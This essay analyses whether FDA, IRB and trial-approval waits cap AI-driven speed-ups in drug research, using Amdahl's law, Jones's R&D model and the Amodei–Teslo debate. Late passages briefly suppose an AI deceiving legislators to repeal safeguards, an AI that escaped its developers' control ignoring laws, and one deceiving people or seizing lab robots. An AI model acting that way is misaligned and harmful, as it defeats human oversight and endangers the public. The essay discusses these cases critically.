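In July 2025, CNN reported, citing current and former FDA officials, that Elsa sometimes invented studies or misrepresented real ones. Some staff still found it useful for meeting notes and summaries. Elsa also couldn't access many of the documents companies had submitted at the time, which limited its use in reviews. The FDA responded that using the tool was voluntary. The report doesn't give an error rate, and Elsa has changed since, so nobody outside the agency can say how often it makes such mistakes now. Reviewers can catch an invented study fairly easily by searching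 for it, but to notice that a summary omits liver damage in two monkeys, they would have to read the original report, which the summary was meant to spare them.

Perfect summaries could save at most the 30 days of the IND review. AI could save more time if it freed reviewers to hold preliminary meetings sooner and give clearer advice about which studies the FDA doesn't need.

### Sending trial data to FDA as it arrives

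On 28 April 2026 FDA announced two "real-time" trials, with AstraZeneca and Amgen. Normally a company collects data from the hospitals, checks and analyzes it, and sends FDA a report, often months after the last patient's visit. In a real-time trial, FDA sees important results while the trial is running, so it can raise a safety problem or agree to the next step sooner.

The FDA says that 45% of the time in drug development is administrative and that trials could be 20 to 40% shorter. The first figure depends heavily on what counts as administrative. Contract negotiations, data cleaning and waiting for a committee could all qualify, and faster data transfer would help only with data cleaning. The 20 to 40% figure is a forecast, because two trials that only recently adopted the method can't show how much time it saves in general.

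If both percentages refer to the same total, the forecast is also ambitious. Cutting the total by 20% would mean eliminating 44% of the administrative time, and cutting it by 40% would mean eliminating 89%. For rentosertib, Xu expects 36 to 48 months from the start of the phase 3 trial to approval, including 12 months of treatment for each patient. A 40% cut is therefore possible without shortening anyone's treatment, but much of it would have to come from faster enrollment, which a direct line to the FDA doesn't provide.

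### Language models as ethics reviewers

Researchers have started testing whether language models can spot ethical problems in a study. In a 2025 issue of the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Kannan Sridharan and Gowri Sivaramakrishnan reported testing four models on seven case studies. They asked each model who should be eligible, which participants were vulnerable, what the consent form should disclose, how the risks compared with the benefits and whether a placebo was justified.

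The models gave broadly similar answers on most points, but with a single prompt they did less well in some cases at judging whether a placebo was suitable, identifying risks and suggesting ways to reduce them. Further prompts improved the answers, but a user who knows to ask again about a missing risk may not have needed the model. The models' consent forms contained all the basic elements, but they used jargon and left out some possible risks, faults a board is supposed to catch.

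Seven cases are too few to estimate how often a model would miss a serious danger. A larger study would also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. If ethics boards disagree as much as the animal committees that Plous and Herzog compared, a model that matched one board's decisions would often disagree with another's. A better test would be to plant known faults in realistic protocols and count how many the model and an ordinary board each find, and how many false alarms each raises.

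Models may be more useful at first for checking consistency. Software could find mismatches between an application and its consent form before the researcher submits them. Investigators in Wisconsin now correct such mismatches during the board's meeting. A mistake by the software would do little harm because the board would still read the documents.

### Votes, meeting dates and the length of the queue

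An AI model can advise an American institutional review board (IRB), but it can't approve a study. Under the federal rules, a study that needs full review must be approved by a majority of the members present, and even an expedited one needs a member's approval. At FDA, a division director or someone acting for the director has to order any clinical hold. If no one orders a hold, a drug trial can start without FDA signing anything, but it still needs an IRB's approval.

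Faster drafting also doesn't change the date of the board's next meeting. Suppose a board meets every 28 days and AI lets researchers submit ten days earlier. For about 36% of studies, a submission deadline would fall within those ten days, so the study would get into an earlier meeting and save 28 days. The average saving would still be ten days, but most studies would save no time.

That calculation holds only if the board has room on its agenda. Suppose a board can review 20 new studies a month and receives 18. If AI makes applications so easy to write that the board receives 24, the backlog grows by four a month. After a year, 48 studies are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than two months, however quickly it was written. The backlog would not form if AI also helped the board review 25 studies a month. But the members would have to trust the tool enough to read less themselves,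 and no study has shown that they can do so safely.

Something similar has already happened with research grants. In July 2025 NIH announced a limit of six applications a year for each lead scientist, saying AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40 in a single round. A review board would find it harder to set such a limit, because researchers may not lawfully begin a study, or make most changes to one, without the board's approval.

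## How much a fixed wait limits a faster researcher

How much a team gains from thinking ten or a hundred times faster depends mainly on how much of a project's time goes to approval waits and observation. Computer engineers calculate this kind of limit with a formula called Amdahl's law. It is named after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

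### Amdahl's law

Take a project's present length as 1. Suppose nobody can shorten a share *g* of it, and the rest, 1 − *g*, goes *k* times faster. The new length is *g* + (1 − *g*)/*k*, and dividing the old length by the new one gives the speed-up:

*speed-up = 1 / (g + (1 − g)/k)*

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, so the speed-up gets closer to 1/*g* but never exceeds it.

| Share of time that stays fixed (*g*) | Rest 2 times faster | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Ceiling (1/*g*) |
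|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If half of a project's time is fixed, doing the rest a hundred times faster is hardly better than doing it ten times faster. If only 5% is fixed, the same improvement more than doubles the overall speed. So an AI that transformed mathematics, where almost nothing has to wait, might do little for a field where trials take most of the time.

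People who accept the arithmetic often disagree about the value of *g*. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the project by less than 5%. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI could address 30% of what slows down aviation, which gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times even if the AI is perfect. He adds that this would still transform the industry. Neither figure was measured, and the formula works only if they are shares of elapsed time rather than hours of work.

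AI also won't speed up every stage equally. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into stages for this reason, and contrasts strong design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with subtler tools for coming up with questions. The formula extends to this case by dividing each stage's share of the time by its own speed-up and adding the results. The overall speed-up is 1 divided by that total.

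### One drug, from preparation to result

The following illustrative schedule combines figures from different sources, and no actual drug followed it. It allows 380 days before an IND (HHS's average), 30 days for FDA's clock, 171 days to open the trial (Vanderbilt's figure for a cancer trial), and 270 days for the trial itself (Mikhail's figure of nine months for a phase 1 trial in China).

| What changes | Preparation | FDA's clock | Start-up | Trial | Total days | Speed-up |
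|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 380 | 30 | 171 | 270 | 851 | 1.0 |
| Preparation ten times faster | 38 | 30 | 171 | 270 | 509 | 1.7 |
| Preparation in no time | 0 | 30 | 171 | 270 | 471 | 1.8 |
| Preparation in no time, start-up in 9 days | 0 | 30 | 9 | 270 | 309 | 2.8 |

The nine days are RECOVERY's famous figure. Horby's account of the trial makes it 13, which would lower the last speed-up only to 2.7.

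Once preparation is ten times faster, making it instant saves only another 38 days. Cutting start-up saves 162 days however long preparation takes, which is 19% of the original 851 days but 34% of the 471 that remain when preparation takes no time. Faster AI therefore makes reforming hospital contracts and reviews proportionally more valuable. FDA's clock also becomes a larger share of the total, rising from under 4% in the first row to about 10% in the last. In that last row, the trial takes 270 of the 309 days, most of which is observation time, though it also includes the time needed to find volunteers.

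The example overstates how much time AI could save in one respect, because it treats all 380 days as work that faster thinking could shorten. Some of that time goes to laboratory work and waiting, including up to 60 days for the meeting with FDA. *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, describes what companies do in this period. They manufacture the drug in batches under different conditions, which alone can take several months, and test it in animals. They also develop the assays, or laboratory tests, that measure its strength. A single new assay for a biological drug can take six months to a year to develop and validate. Once all this is finished, writing the application takes only a few weeks.

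If AI shortened only the writing, and the writing took four weeks, the total would fall from 851 days to 823. The company would save about as much time if Congress abolished FDA's 30-day review. Nobody has published how much of the 380 days is work that AI could do instantly. If half of it were, the total would be 661 days, a speed-up of 1.3 times.

The rules account for some of the laboratory work. IFP estimates that an American program takes 26.5 months from choosing a drug to giving the first dose, compared with 19 months in Australia, mostly because American companies do more to document and validate their manufacturing. On those figures, a company could reach its first volunteer 1.4 times faster by going to Australia, even with the same software. But IFP based its estimates largely on interviews with people in the industry, and both estimates are well above the 12 months that Paul and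 colleagues at Eli Lilly allowed for this stage.

The example also assumes that each step starts when the last one ends. FDA's pilot encourages companies to arrange ethics review and prepare hospitals while they are still working on the IND. If a company could fit all 171 days of start-up into the preparation period, it would finish in 680 days instead of 851, without any step getting faster. But if AI then made the preparation instant, start-up could overlap only with FDA's 30-day review. The total would fall to 441 days, so eliminating 380 days of work would save only 239. Speeding up one of two overlapping steps saves time only until the other becomes the slower one.

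### Five studies side by side or in succession

A fixed wait delays each project but doesn't limit how many can wait at once. If AI lets a company design a hundred promising drugs instead of ten, the company can file a hundred INDs on the same day, and all the 30-day waits will run at the same time. It would get ten times as many results, each no later than before. In practice it would run short of money, patients, hospital staff or reviewers' time, but those are limits on capacity, which can be expanded.

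The wait matters much more when one experiment has to follow another. Suppose the gene therapy team needs five human studies to get its treatment right, and uses the results of each to redesign the therapy for the next. Every new version needs its own preparation, IND, start-up and trial. The table compares this sequence with testing five versions at once, using the figures from the illustration.

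| What changes | Five versions side by side | Five versions in succession |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 851 days | 4,255 days (11.7 years) |
| Preparation in no time | 471 days | 2,355 days (6.5 years) |
| Preparation in no time, start-up in 9 days | 309 days | 1,545 days (4.2 years) |

Even if preparation were instant, a team that tests five versions one after another would spend 1,005 days, nearly three years, waiting for FDA review and for hospitals to open its trials. A team that tests all five at once would wait 201 days. But it would design versions two through five without any human results, so it would learn less from each and might expose volunteers to a problem that the first study would have revealed.

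Successive studies don't always involve this much delay. A company that keeps the same drug and changes only the dose or the type of patient can usually work under its existing IND. It then avoids most of the preparation and the 30-day wait, but the review boards must still approve the change. IFP gives an example from dose-finding trials, which traditionally treat three patients at each dose before raising it. If the first two patients show that the dose is too low to have any effect, the company can either give a third patient a dose it knows is useless or apply to change the protocol, which can take months. IFP includes the wait for FDA's feedback in that time, although HHS says sponsors don't always have to wait for it.

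A cleverer researcher might also need fewer rounds. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* anticipates this reply from AI enthusiasts, who expect future systems to design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate the ones that people couldn't make. If preparation were instant and better predictions cut the five rounds to two, the team would finish in 942 days instead of 4,255, which is 4.5 times faster. Faster preparation alone could make the team at most 1.8 times faster, but that limit comes from Amdahl's law, which assumes the list of steps stays the same.

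Drugs that fail less often would help in the same way. IFP says about 90% of new medicines fail between the laboratory and the market. At that rate, a group testing one drug after another would need ten attempts on average to find one that worked. If AI doubled the success rate to 20%, the group would need five, which would halve the time spent on approvals without changing any rules. Whether AI can do this is still uncertain. Rentosertib, for example, has not finished phase 3.

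Amodei has speculated that better-designed drugs will make trials faster, perhaps cutting them to a year. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, calls this view common but flawed, because the biggest barriers are rarely a lack of intelligence. Amodei is right that a more effective drug can be tested in a smaller trial. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to roughly a quarter, and a smaller trial finishes recruiting sooner. But hospitals still have to open as trial sites, and any required follow-up, such as a year per patient, takes just as long.

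### When a laboratory can move its money

A laboratory that saves money on one task can spend it on another, but Amdahl's law leaves this out because it treats the slow part of a project as fixed. The economist Benjamin Jones includes it in a model of how AI affects research, presented in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). The model treats research as a long list of tasks that a laboratory pays either people or machines to do. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how far good work on one task can make up for slow work on another.

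A number called θ (theta) represents the last of these, and it sets how the outputs of the separate tasks average into overall progress. At θ = 1 the average is the ordinary mean, so very good work on one task makes up for poor work on the rest. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the low values. If two equally important tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, their harmonic mean rises only toward 2. Amdahl's law uses the same kind of average.

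The ceiling on progress at θ = −1 takes a few steps to derive. Jones assumes that a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and two-thirds on people, roughly the split in American research spending. If that split is optimal, the laboratory also spends a third of its time on the machines' tasks. An advance that takes nine months would then need three months for the machines' tasks and six for the people's.

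Now let AI do the machines' tasks instantly and for nothing. Six months of work remain, so the speed-up is 9/6, or 1.5, just as Amdahl's law predicts. But a third of the budget is now free. The laboratory spends it on people, which raises their budget by half and cuts their six months to four. The speed-up becomes 9/4, or 2.25. In general, if AI becomes arbitrarily good at tasks that took up a share *s* of the spending, then

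*ceiling = 1 / (1 − s)^(1 − 1/θ)*

At θ = −1 the exponent is 2, so Jones's ceiling is the square of Amdahl's. At θ = −½, where tasks substitute for one another more easily, the exponent is 3 and the ceiling is about 3.4.

Even the ceiling of 2.25 requires AI to replace everything the laboratory spends on machines, including microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI can replace only half of that, the ceiling falls to 1.44.

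Progress speeds up much more when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With unlimited ability at its tasks and θ = −1, the ceiling rises from 2.25 to 4 if AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, to 9 for half, and to 225 for 90%. Jones concludes that how widely AI can work matters more than how brilliant it is. He applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, millions of geniuses would not make progress ten times faster.

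Jones's value for θ comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields, in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor found that θ was negative in every field and about −1 in the typical one. That study looked at what happens when the people on a team vary, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. The example is convincing for tools that do one narrow task, but it is weaker evidence about a system that can do most of an economist's job, which is the case where progress could speed up enormously in his model.

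### A wait that money can't shorten

Jones's laboratory gets from 1.5 to 2.25 by spending more on whatever is slow. A company can shorten some approval delays in the same way, by hiring another contract lawyer or paying a commercial review board that meets more often. But the FDA's 30-day wait and six months of watching for liver damage take as long for a rich company as for a poor one.

If every advance in the nine-month example also requires a three-month wait that nobody can shorten, it takes 12 months to begin with. When AI becomes perfect at the machines' tasks and the laboratory moves its money, the work falls to four months and the total to seven, so the speed-up is 1.7 instead of 2.25. If AI also takes over 90% of the human tasks, the work takes about a day, but the advance still takes about three months. Jones's ceiling of 225 therefore falls to just under 4, and 4 is Amdahl's ceiling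 for a project in which a quarter of the original time is fixed.

The drop from 225 to 4 applies to research where each advance depends on the previous one. A field with many independent projects could still produce results at close to the higher rate, though each result would arrive three months late.

The law also limits how many research tasks AI can take over. An IRB member's vote is a human task in Jones's model because federal rules reserve it for a person, however well a language model could judge the protocol. Better AI alone therefore won't raise the share of research that AI can perform to 100%.

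Jones's figures describe the initial effect of better AI, with wages and prices held fixed. He expects smaller gains in economic growth in the long run, because discoveries get harder as the easier ones run out. But even a modest speed-up can matter a great deal if it lasts. Jones calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make people about 50 times richer after 150 years, compared with about 15 times richer at the old rate.

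### Whether returns to intelligence level off

Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* that a similar limit applies to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part and an intelligence part, which covers anything people can do remotely. Physical work changes the world and intelligence makes that work more effective, so each needs the other. If the physical part stays the same, each further gain in intelligence adds less than the one before, which they call "intelligence saturation". For example, a better recipe improves a meal, but someone still has to cook it, and in the same kitchen each further improvement to the recipe adds less.

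Kording and Marinescu use the same mathematics as Jones, an average in which the scarce input counts most, but they are mainly interested in wages and total output. They take their estimate of how easily intelligence can replace physical work from studies of labor and machinery in factories, and that estimate may not hold for a laboratory.

Their evidence for saturation is suggestive. People with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and adding researchers has contributed less and less to growth. But differences between people are small compared with the difference between a person and the systems that AI companies hope to build, so we can't infer from these findings where saturation would begin.

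The conclusion also depends on software and physical work remaining complements. If software could increasingly replace physical work, as a reliable simulation might replace an animal study, output could keep growing as AI improved, even if physical work did not increase. For drug research, the accuracy of such simulations would then matter more than the AI's speed.

Approvals don't fit well into Kording and Marinescu's division of the economy. An ethics board can do nearly all its work by video call, so their definition puts its review in the intelligence part, where they assume AI may eventually replace people entirely. The limit they describe comes from bodies, buildings and machines, which explains the length of a 12-month trial. But the wait for a board's vote comes from a rule about who may decide.

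## Could AI get past these approvals without a change in the law?

A rule that only people may vote on a study lasts until somebody changes it, however capable AI becomes. Rules like this are one reason to expect approvals to hold AI back in science. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Important discoveries need experiments that somebody has to approve.
2. Approval doesn't get quicker when researchers think faster.
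3. Laws and institutions change slowly.
4. Approvals will therefore limit how much AI can speed up science.

The argument is convincing for a new gene therapy but plainly wrong for a new theorem. People mostly disagree about how much of science resembles the gene therapy, and how long the rules would last if AI greatly increased the benefits lost by keeping them.

### Which discoveries need approval

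Mathematics is the clearest exception to the first premise. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about polynomials. Nobody had to approve the work. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted there, thinks such successes won't carry over to most of what matters. He argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones. Biologists mostly have to get new facts from experiments.

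Many of these experiments need little approval, though. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. One of his examples is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer researcher might have seen this sooner. Much of the early work used bacteria and purified molecules, which committees barely regulate. Amodei thinks AI could make discoveries like this at least ten times as fast.

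Other items on Amodei's list needed more permission. Researchers who control neurons with light usually work on live animals, and the cancer treatment CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells, had to be tried in patients before anyone knew it worked. His figure of "more than half" is also an informed guess.

For medicines, the first premise is almost always true, and discovery may not be the slow part. In *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, a conversation with Saloni Dattani, the global health funder Jacob Trefethen says that most of the bottlenecks are outside discovery. Santoro (2026) similarly argues that AI has transformed the search for molecules, which was never the costly, failure-prone part of making a medicine.

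### Whether approval can get quicker

The second premise is too strong. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, describe slow ethics review as an information-processing bottleneck, which would make it a task well suited to AI. They are partly right, since software could catch many of the inconsistencies that boards and researchers now write to each other about. But a board's vote and FDA's 30-day review period don't depend on how fast anyone processes information.

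Faster applicants can even make the delays worse. *How AI could slow scientific progress* compares speeding up the production of research to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei similarly predicted that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

### Amodei's case for a year per drug

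Amodei lists legal requirements on trials among the things that limit what intelligence can achieve, along with the speed of living cells, a lack of data and the laws of physics. He also thinks trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their slowness to the weak effects of the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large trial to find out whether it does more good than harm. A drug that worked very well would need a smaller trial, and regulators would find the decision easier.

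He estimates that such a drug could take about a year from start to finish. If companies tested many at once, and each needed only a few tries, he thinks AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is very skeptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers have to learn from one before designing the next.

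The forecast depends heavily on the one-year figure. OpenAI says in its paper on AI and medicine that clinical trials now take nearly 7.5 years on average. At that speed, ten years is enough for one complete attempt at a drug and the start of a second, compared with ten attempts in succession if each took one year.

Amodei's main example of a fast approval is the COVID-19 vaccines, but they had advance government funding and were tested against a fast-spreading virus. A company testing a drug for a slowly progressing disease would have neither advantage.

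Amodei thinks AI might make it possible to double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he acknowledges in a footnote that we might not know by then that it was possible, because a study would have to run for longer. If regulators required proof of longer life before a drug went on sale, patients would have to wait for the study to finish. Some of the progress he forecasts could therefore be treatments that exist but that few people can get.

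### Teslo's reply

Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and faster, wrote her 2026 reply after Patel interviewed Amodei. She credits Amodei with predicting that trials will take a year, but in the interview Patel raised that figure by asking him to suppose a one-year trial. Amodei said only that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to him because he had used roughly the same figure in his essay.

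Teslo objects that he treats two separate variables as one. The first is a drug's chance of success, which AI might raise by designing better molecules. The second is the speed of the trial, which depends on how fast hospitals recruit patients, what regulators ask for and how long the drug's effect on the disease takes to appear. Even a company that is almost certain its drug works can need years to prove it.

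Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats without ovaries, which lose bone much as women do. Results in these rats predict results in humans unusually well. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates are now in late-stage development. A phase 3 osteoporosis trial typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

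This is good evidence that a high success rate doesn't make a trial short, but weaker evidence that approvals are the problem, because the three to five years are spent observing patients. Most patients don't break a bone in any given year, so even without ethics boards, researchers would have to wait just as long for enough fractures to compare the two groups.

The example also doesn't fully answer Amodei's argument, which depends on how *much* a drug helps rather than how likely it is to help. Suppose a trial splits 10,000 people equally between a drug and a placebo, and 1% of the placebo group has a fracture each year. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that prevents a fifth of fractures, researchers would need to record about 840 fractures, which would take more than nine years. If the drug prevented half of fractures, they would need only about 90 and could finish in roughly 14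 months.

So a much better drug can make a trial much shorter, even when the disease progresses slowly. But osteoporosis patients already have effective drugs, and it may be unethical to give thousands of high-risk people a placebo instead. A new drug would have to beat the existing ones, which leaves a smaller difference to detect. Regulators would probably also want to watch for rare side effects for longer than 14 months.

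Teslo also argues that AI would need data from human trials to learn to design such good drugs. Large trials mainly confirm that a drug works, she says, while small early ones help researchers learn how it behaves in the body. Most AI systems for drug development have learned from data on cells and animals, which are imperfect models of human biology. Better AI and faster early trials therefore depend on each other.

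Amodei expects AI to find quicker ways of learning, such as cell models or simulations that predict human reactions accurately. It might, but researchers would still have to check the predictions against results in actual patients before relying on them. At least the first few rounds of checking would take as long as ordinary trials.

The length of trials also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which the economist Eric Budish and colleagues examined private spending on cancer research. The FDA accepted an early measurement in place of survival in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, compared with about half for solid tumors. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment. Budish's team estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI designs good drugs for every disease but trials stay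 slow, companies will probably concentrate on diseases where trials give results quickly and neglect aging.

### Whether the rules would hold

The changes to trial rules in Britain, China and the US took from three months to more than four years, so most would fit within Amodei's 5 to 10 years. The slowest is FDA's single-IRB rule, which is still unfinished almost ten years after Congress called for FDA's rules to change.

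In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider a related objection, that regulating the training and use of AI will prevent explosive growth, meaning a rise in world output of more than 30% a year. They judge this "unlikely" because the money at stake would give governments strong reasons not to adopt restrictions, or to drop them. Countries would also struggle to coordinate, especially if AI brought military advantages. Their historical example is England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. People smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

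Erdil and Besiroglu are writing about rules for AI itself, so their conclusion doesn't automatically cover approvals for trials. Their argument about competition between countries still applies, because companies can go elsewhere if one government makes early trials slow. Their argument about smuggling doesn't apply. A factory owner could profit from a smuggled loom, but a drug company needs the regulator to accept its results and can't legally sell a drug based on a secret trial.

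Explosive growth also wouldn't require faster drug approval. In one of their models, automating 90% of tasks could raise output a hundredfold, even if the remaining tasks still limited production. That result assumes that workers and machines can move to the remaining tasks, but moving them wouldn't shorten a six-month watch for side effects. Still, most of the economy doesn't need clinical trials, so it could grow very fast while drug approval took about as long as it does now.

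Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect the rules to matter more. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, partly because safety limits how fast people can adopt it in high-stakes work. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could only gradually expose other road users to them. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar "hard limits" on how fast AI can acquire knowledge that requires experiments on people, including drug tests. They doubt that societies will or should allow a rapid increase in such experiments.

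This last point is a moral claim as well as a forecast. Even if AI made the experiments easy to design, the volunteers would still bear the risk, so people might choose to keep the approvals.

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's other evidence is less relevant to AI-designed drugs. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Hospitals have good reason to adopt a tool like that slowly. But a doctor can prescribe an AI-designed pill like any other, and Amodei points out that successful medicines usually reach patients once regulators approve them. For these drugs, the limits they describe therefore apply mainly to the years before approval. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical work but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate its overall impact.

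Amodei is more optimistic about rich countries. He told Patel that regulators find it hard to stop something that is clearly the best option and worth a lot of money. As an example, he said that almost everyone in Congress favors restricting American chip sales to China, but the sales continue because they are so profitable.

The history of drug regulation is a reason for doubt. Drug companies have stood to make a great deal of money from faster approval for decades, yet FDA still reviews every IND. A legislator who loosens the rules can expect blame if a volunteer dies, whereas patients who die waiting for a treatment rarely know that a rule delayed it. Amodei may be right that a spectacular drug would change this, but regulators will know that a drug is spectacular only after it has been tested, so its success would speed up the last stages more than the first.

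### Six ways round the wait

Amodei expects AI to gradually find ways around these limits. Most of these workarounds require a decision by some institution, though usually not a new law, and a few require nobody's agreement.

| Way round | Whose decision it needs | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments outside the rules | Nobody's | Showing that the result holds in patients |
| Many projects at once | Nobody's beyond the usual approvals | Each project's own wait |
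| Better models in place of animals or people | The drug regulator | Checking the model against human results |
| Surrogate endpoints | The drug regulator | Measuring the surrogate |
| Trials in permissive countries | The host country; the home regulator before sale | Recruitment and follow-up |
| Persuading legislators | A legislature, and often an agency afterward | Drafting, consultation and putting the law into effect |

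Any researcher can already run experiments that don't require approval. AI could expand the range of these experiments by finding test-tube methods to answer questions that now require live animals. This may be enough for basic biology, but a treatment must eventually be tested in people, so it only postpones the wait for approval.

*Parallel work* produces more results but doesn't make any single result arrive sooner. It also uses up patients and money. Testing a hundred osteoporosis drugs in the usual way would take at least a million volunteers and $50 billion. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so parallel work should help most there.

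*Better models* could save more time, but regulators would have to trust them a great deal. The rat model of osteoporosis is among the best in medicine, yet about one in six of the osteoporosis drugs that reach phase 3 still fails there. Even if a new model cut that to one in fifty, regulators would have to decide whether 98% was good enough to skip the trial. They might say yes for a fatal disease with no treatment and no for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades. Proving the 98% would also take a long record of predictions and human results.

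*Surrogate endpoints* are early measurements that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. In osteoporosis the obvious one is bone density, which doctors can measure with an X-ray scan instead of waiting for fractures. On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in trials involving postmenopausal women at risk of fracture (FDA, 2025).

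This should shorten the trials, though researchers still have to compare each patient's bone density at the start with her density 24 months later, according to epocrates' *FDA qualifies hip bone density as surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis drug trials* (2026). A trial that would have followed patients for three to five years could therefore save one to three years of follow-up. Each extra year of a trial can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), partly because the company has less time to sell the drug under patent.

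Getting FDA to qualify a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials took 12 years. According to *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), from the bone research society ASBMR, the proposal came from a cross-sector partnership started by a consortium at the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years* reports that no other team has won approval for a surrogate endpoint through FDA's qualification program, although FDA also accepts surrogates case by case.

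Teslo, who studied the project, says the delays came from outside the science. Companies kept their trial data separate, few funders wanted to pay for something every competitor could use, and FDA's process was long and hard to follow. AI could have analyzed the data faster, but it couldn't have made the companies share them. If governments required data sharing in advance, the next surrogate might take far less than 12 years.

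Regulators have good reason to be careful here, because a surrogate can mislead. In a trial that Lawrence Riggs and colleagues published in 1990, fluoride raised the bone density of women's spines by about a third over four years. Yet the women had no significant reduction in spinal fractures and had more fractures elsewhere. The new bone was denser but apparently not stronger. AI might find surrogates that predict outcomes better, but these could still fail for a drug that works in an unfamiliar way.

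*Permissive countries* already let companies start early trials sooner. Amodei also imagines AI helping to create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy, though these would need hospitals, trained staff and patients as well as lenient laws. Teslo would rather the US copied Australia. Accredited ethics boards with more scientific expertise would review most early trials of small-molecule drugs, and FDA would be notified rather than asked for permission. FDA could still stop a trial, and would step in on riskier products such as new gene therapies. She says Australian sites can start dosing about twice as fast as American ones, but she relies on informal interviews with industry leaders, and the Institute for Progress's estimates imply a smaller advantage.

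*Persuading legislators* is the only one of these routes that always means changing the law. AI could help gather evidence. For example, nobody has measured how many people ethics review protects, and a language model could read tens of thousands of old decision letters to see what boards changed. That would inform the argument but not settle it, because people also disagree about how much risk to accept. Amodei limits his suggestions to what is ethical, and that limit matters here because an AI system that deceived legislators into repealing a law would be defeating the safeguard rather than reforming it.

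### People and systems that ignore the rules

Approval requirements delay only the people who comply with them. Amodei says an AI system with the right values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to speed up its research. A hostile government might, and so might an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. In that case, approvals could delay a vaccine more than they delayed the release of the pathogen it was meant to stop.

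This has happened with governments before. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons program in history. Its scientists didn't need a foreign regulator's permission, and other countries had no right to inspect its laboratories.

An attacker also doesn't have to show that a product is safe and works, whereas Moderna had to test its vaccine in tens of thousands of people. Removing approvals from medicine would narrow this gap only slightly, because most of the vaccine's development time went into those tests.

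But breaking the rules doesn't remove the practical obstacles. An attacker still needs a laboratory, equipment, the organism and people who know how to handle it, and has to wait just as long for cells to grow. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax bacteria over part of Tokyo. It had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. An AI adviser might have caught that mistake, so the example is less reassuring than it used to be.

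Software cannot physically handle materials or equipment, so an AI system acting alone would have to hire people, deceive them or take control of laboratory robots. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials and directing experiments over the internet. Suppliers can check who is placing each order and what the material is for, and police can investigate suspicious orders. These checks work best against individuals and small groups, and are much less effective against a state that makes its own equipment and controls its own police.

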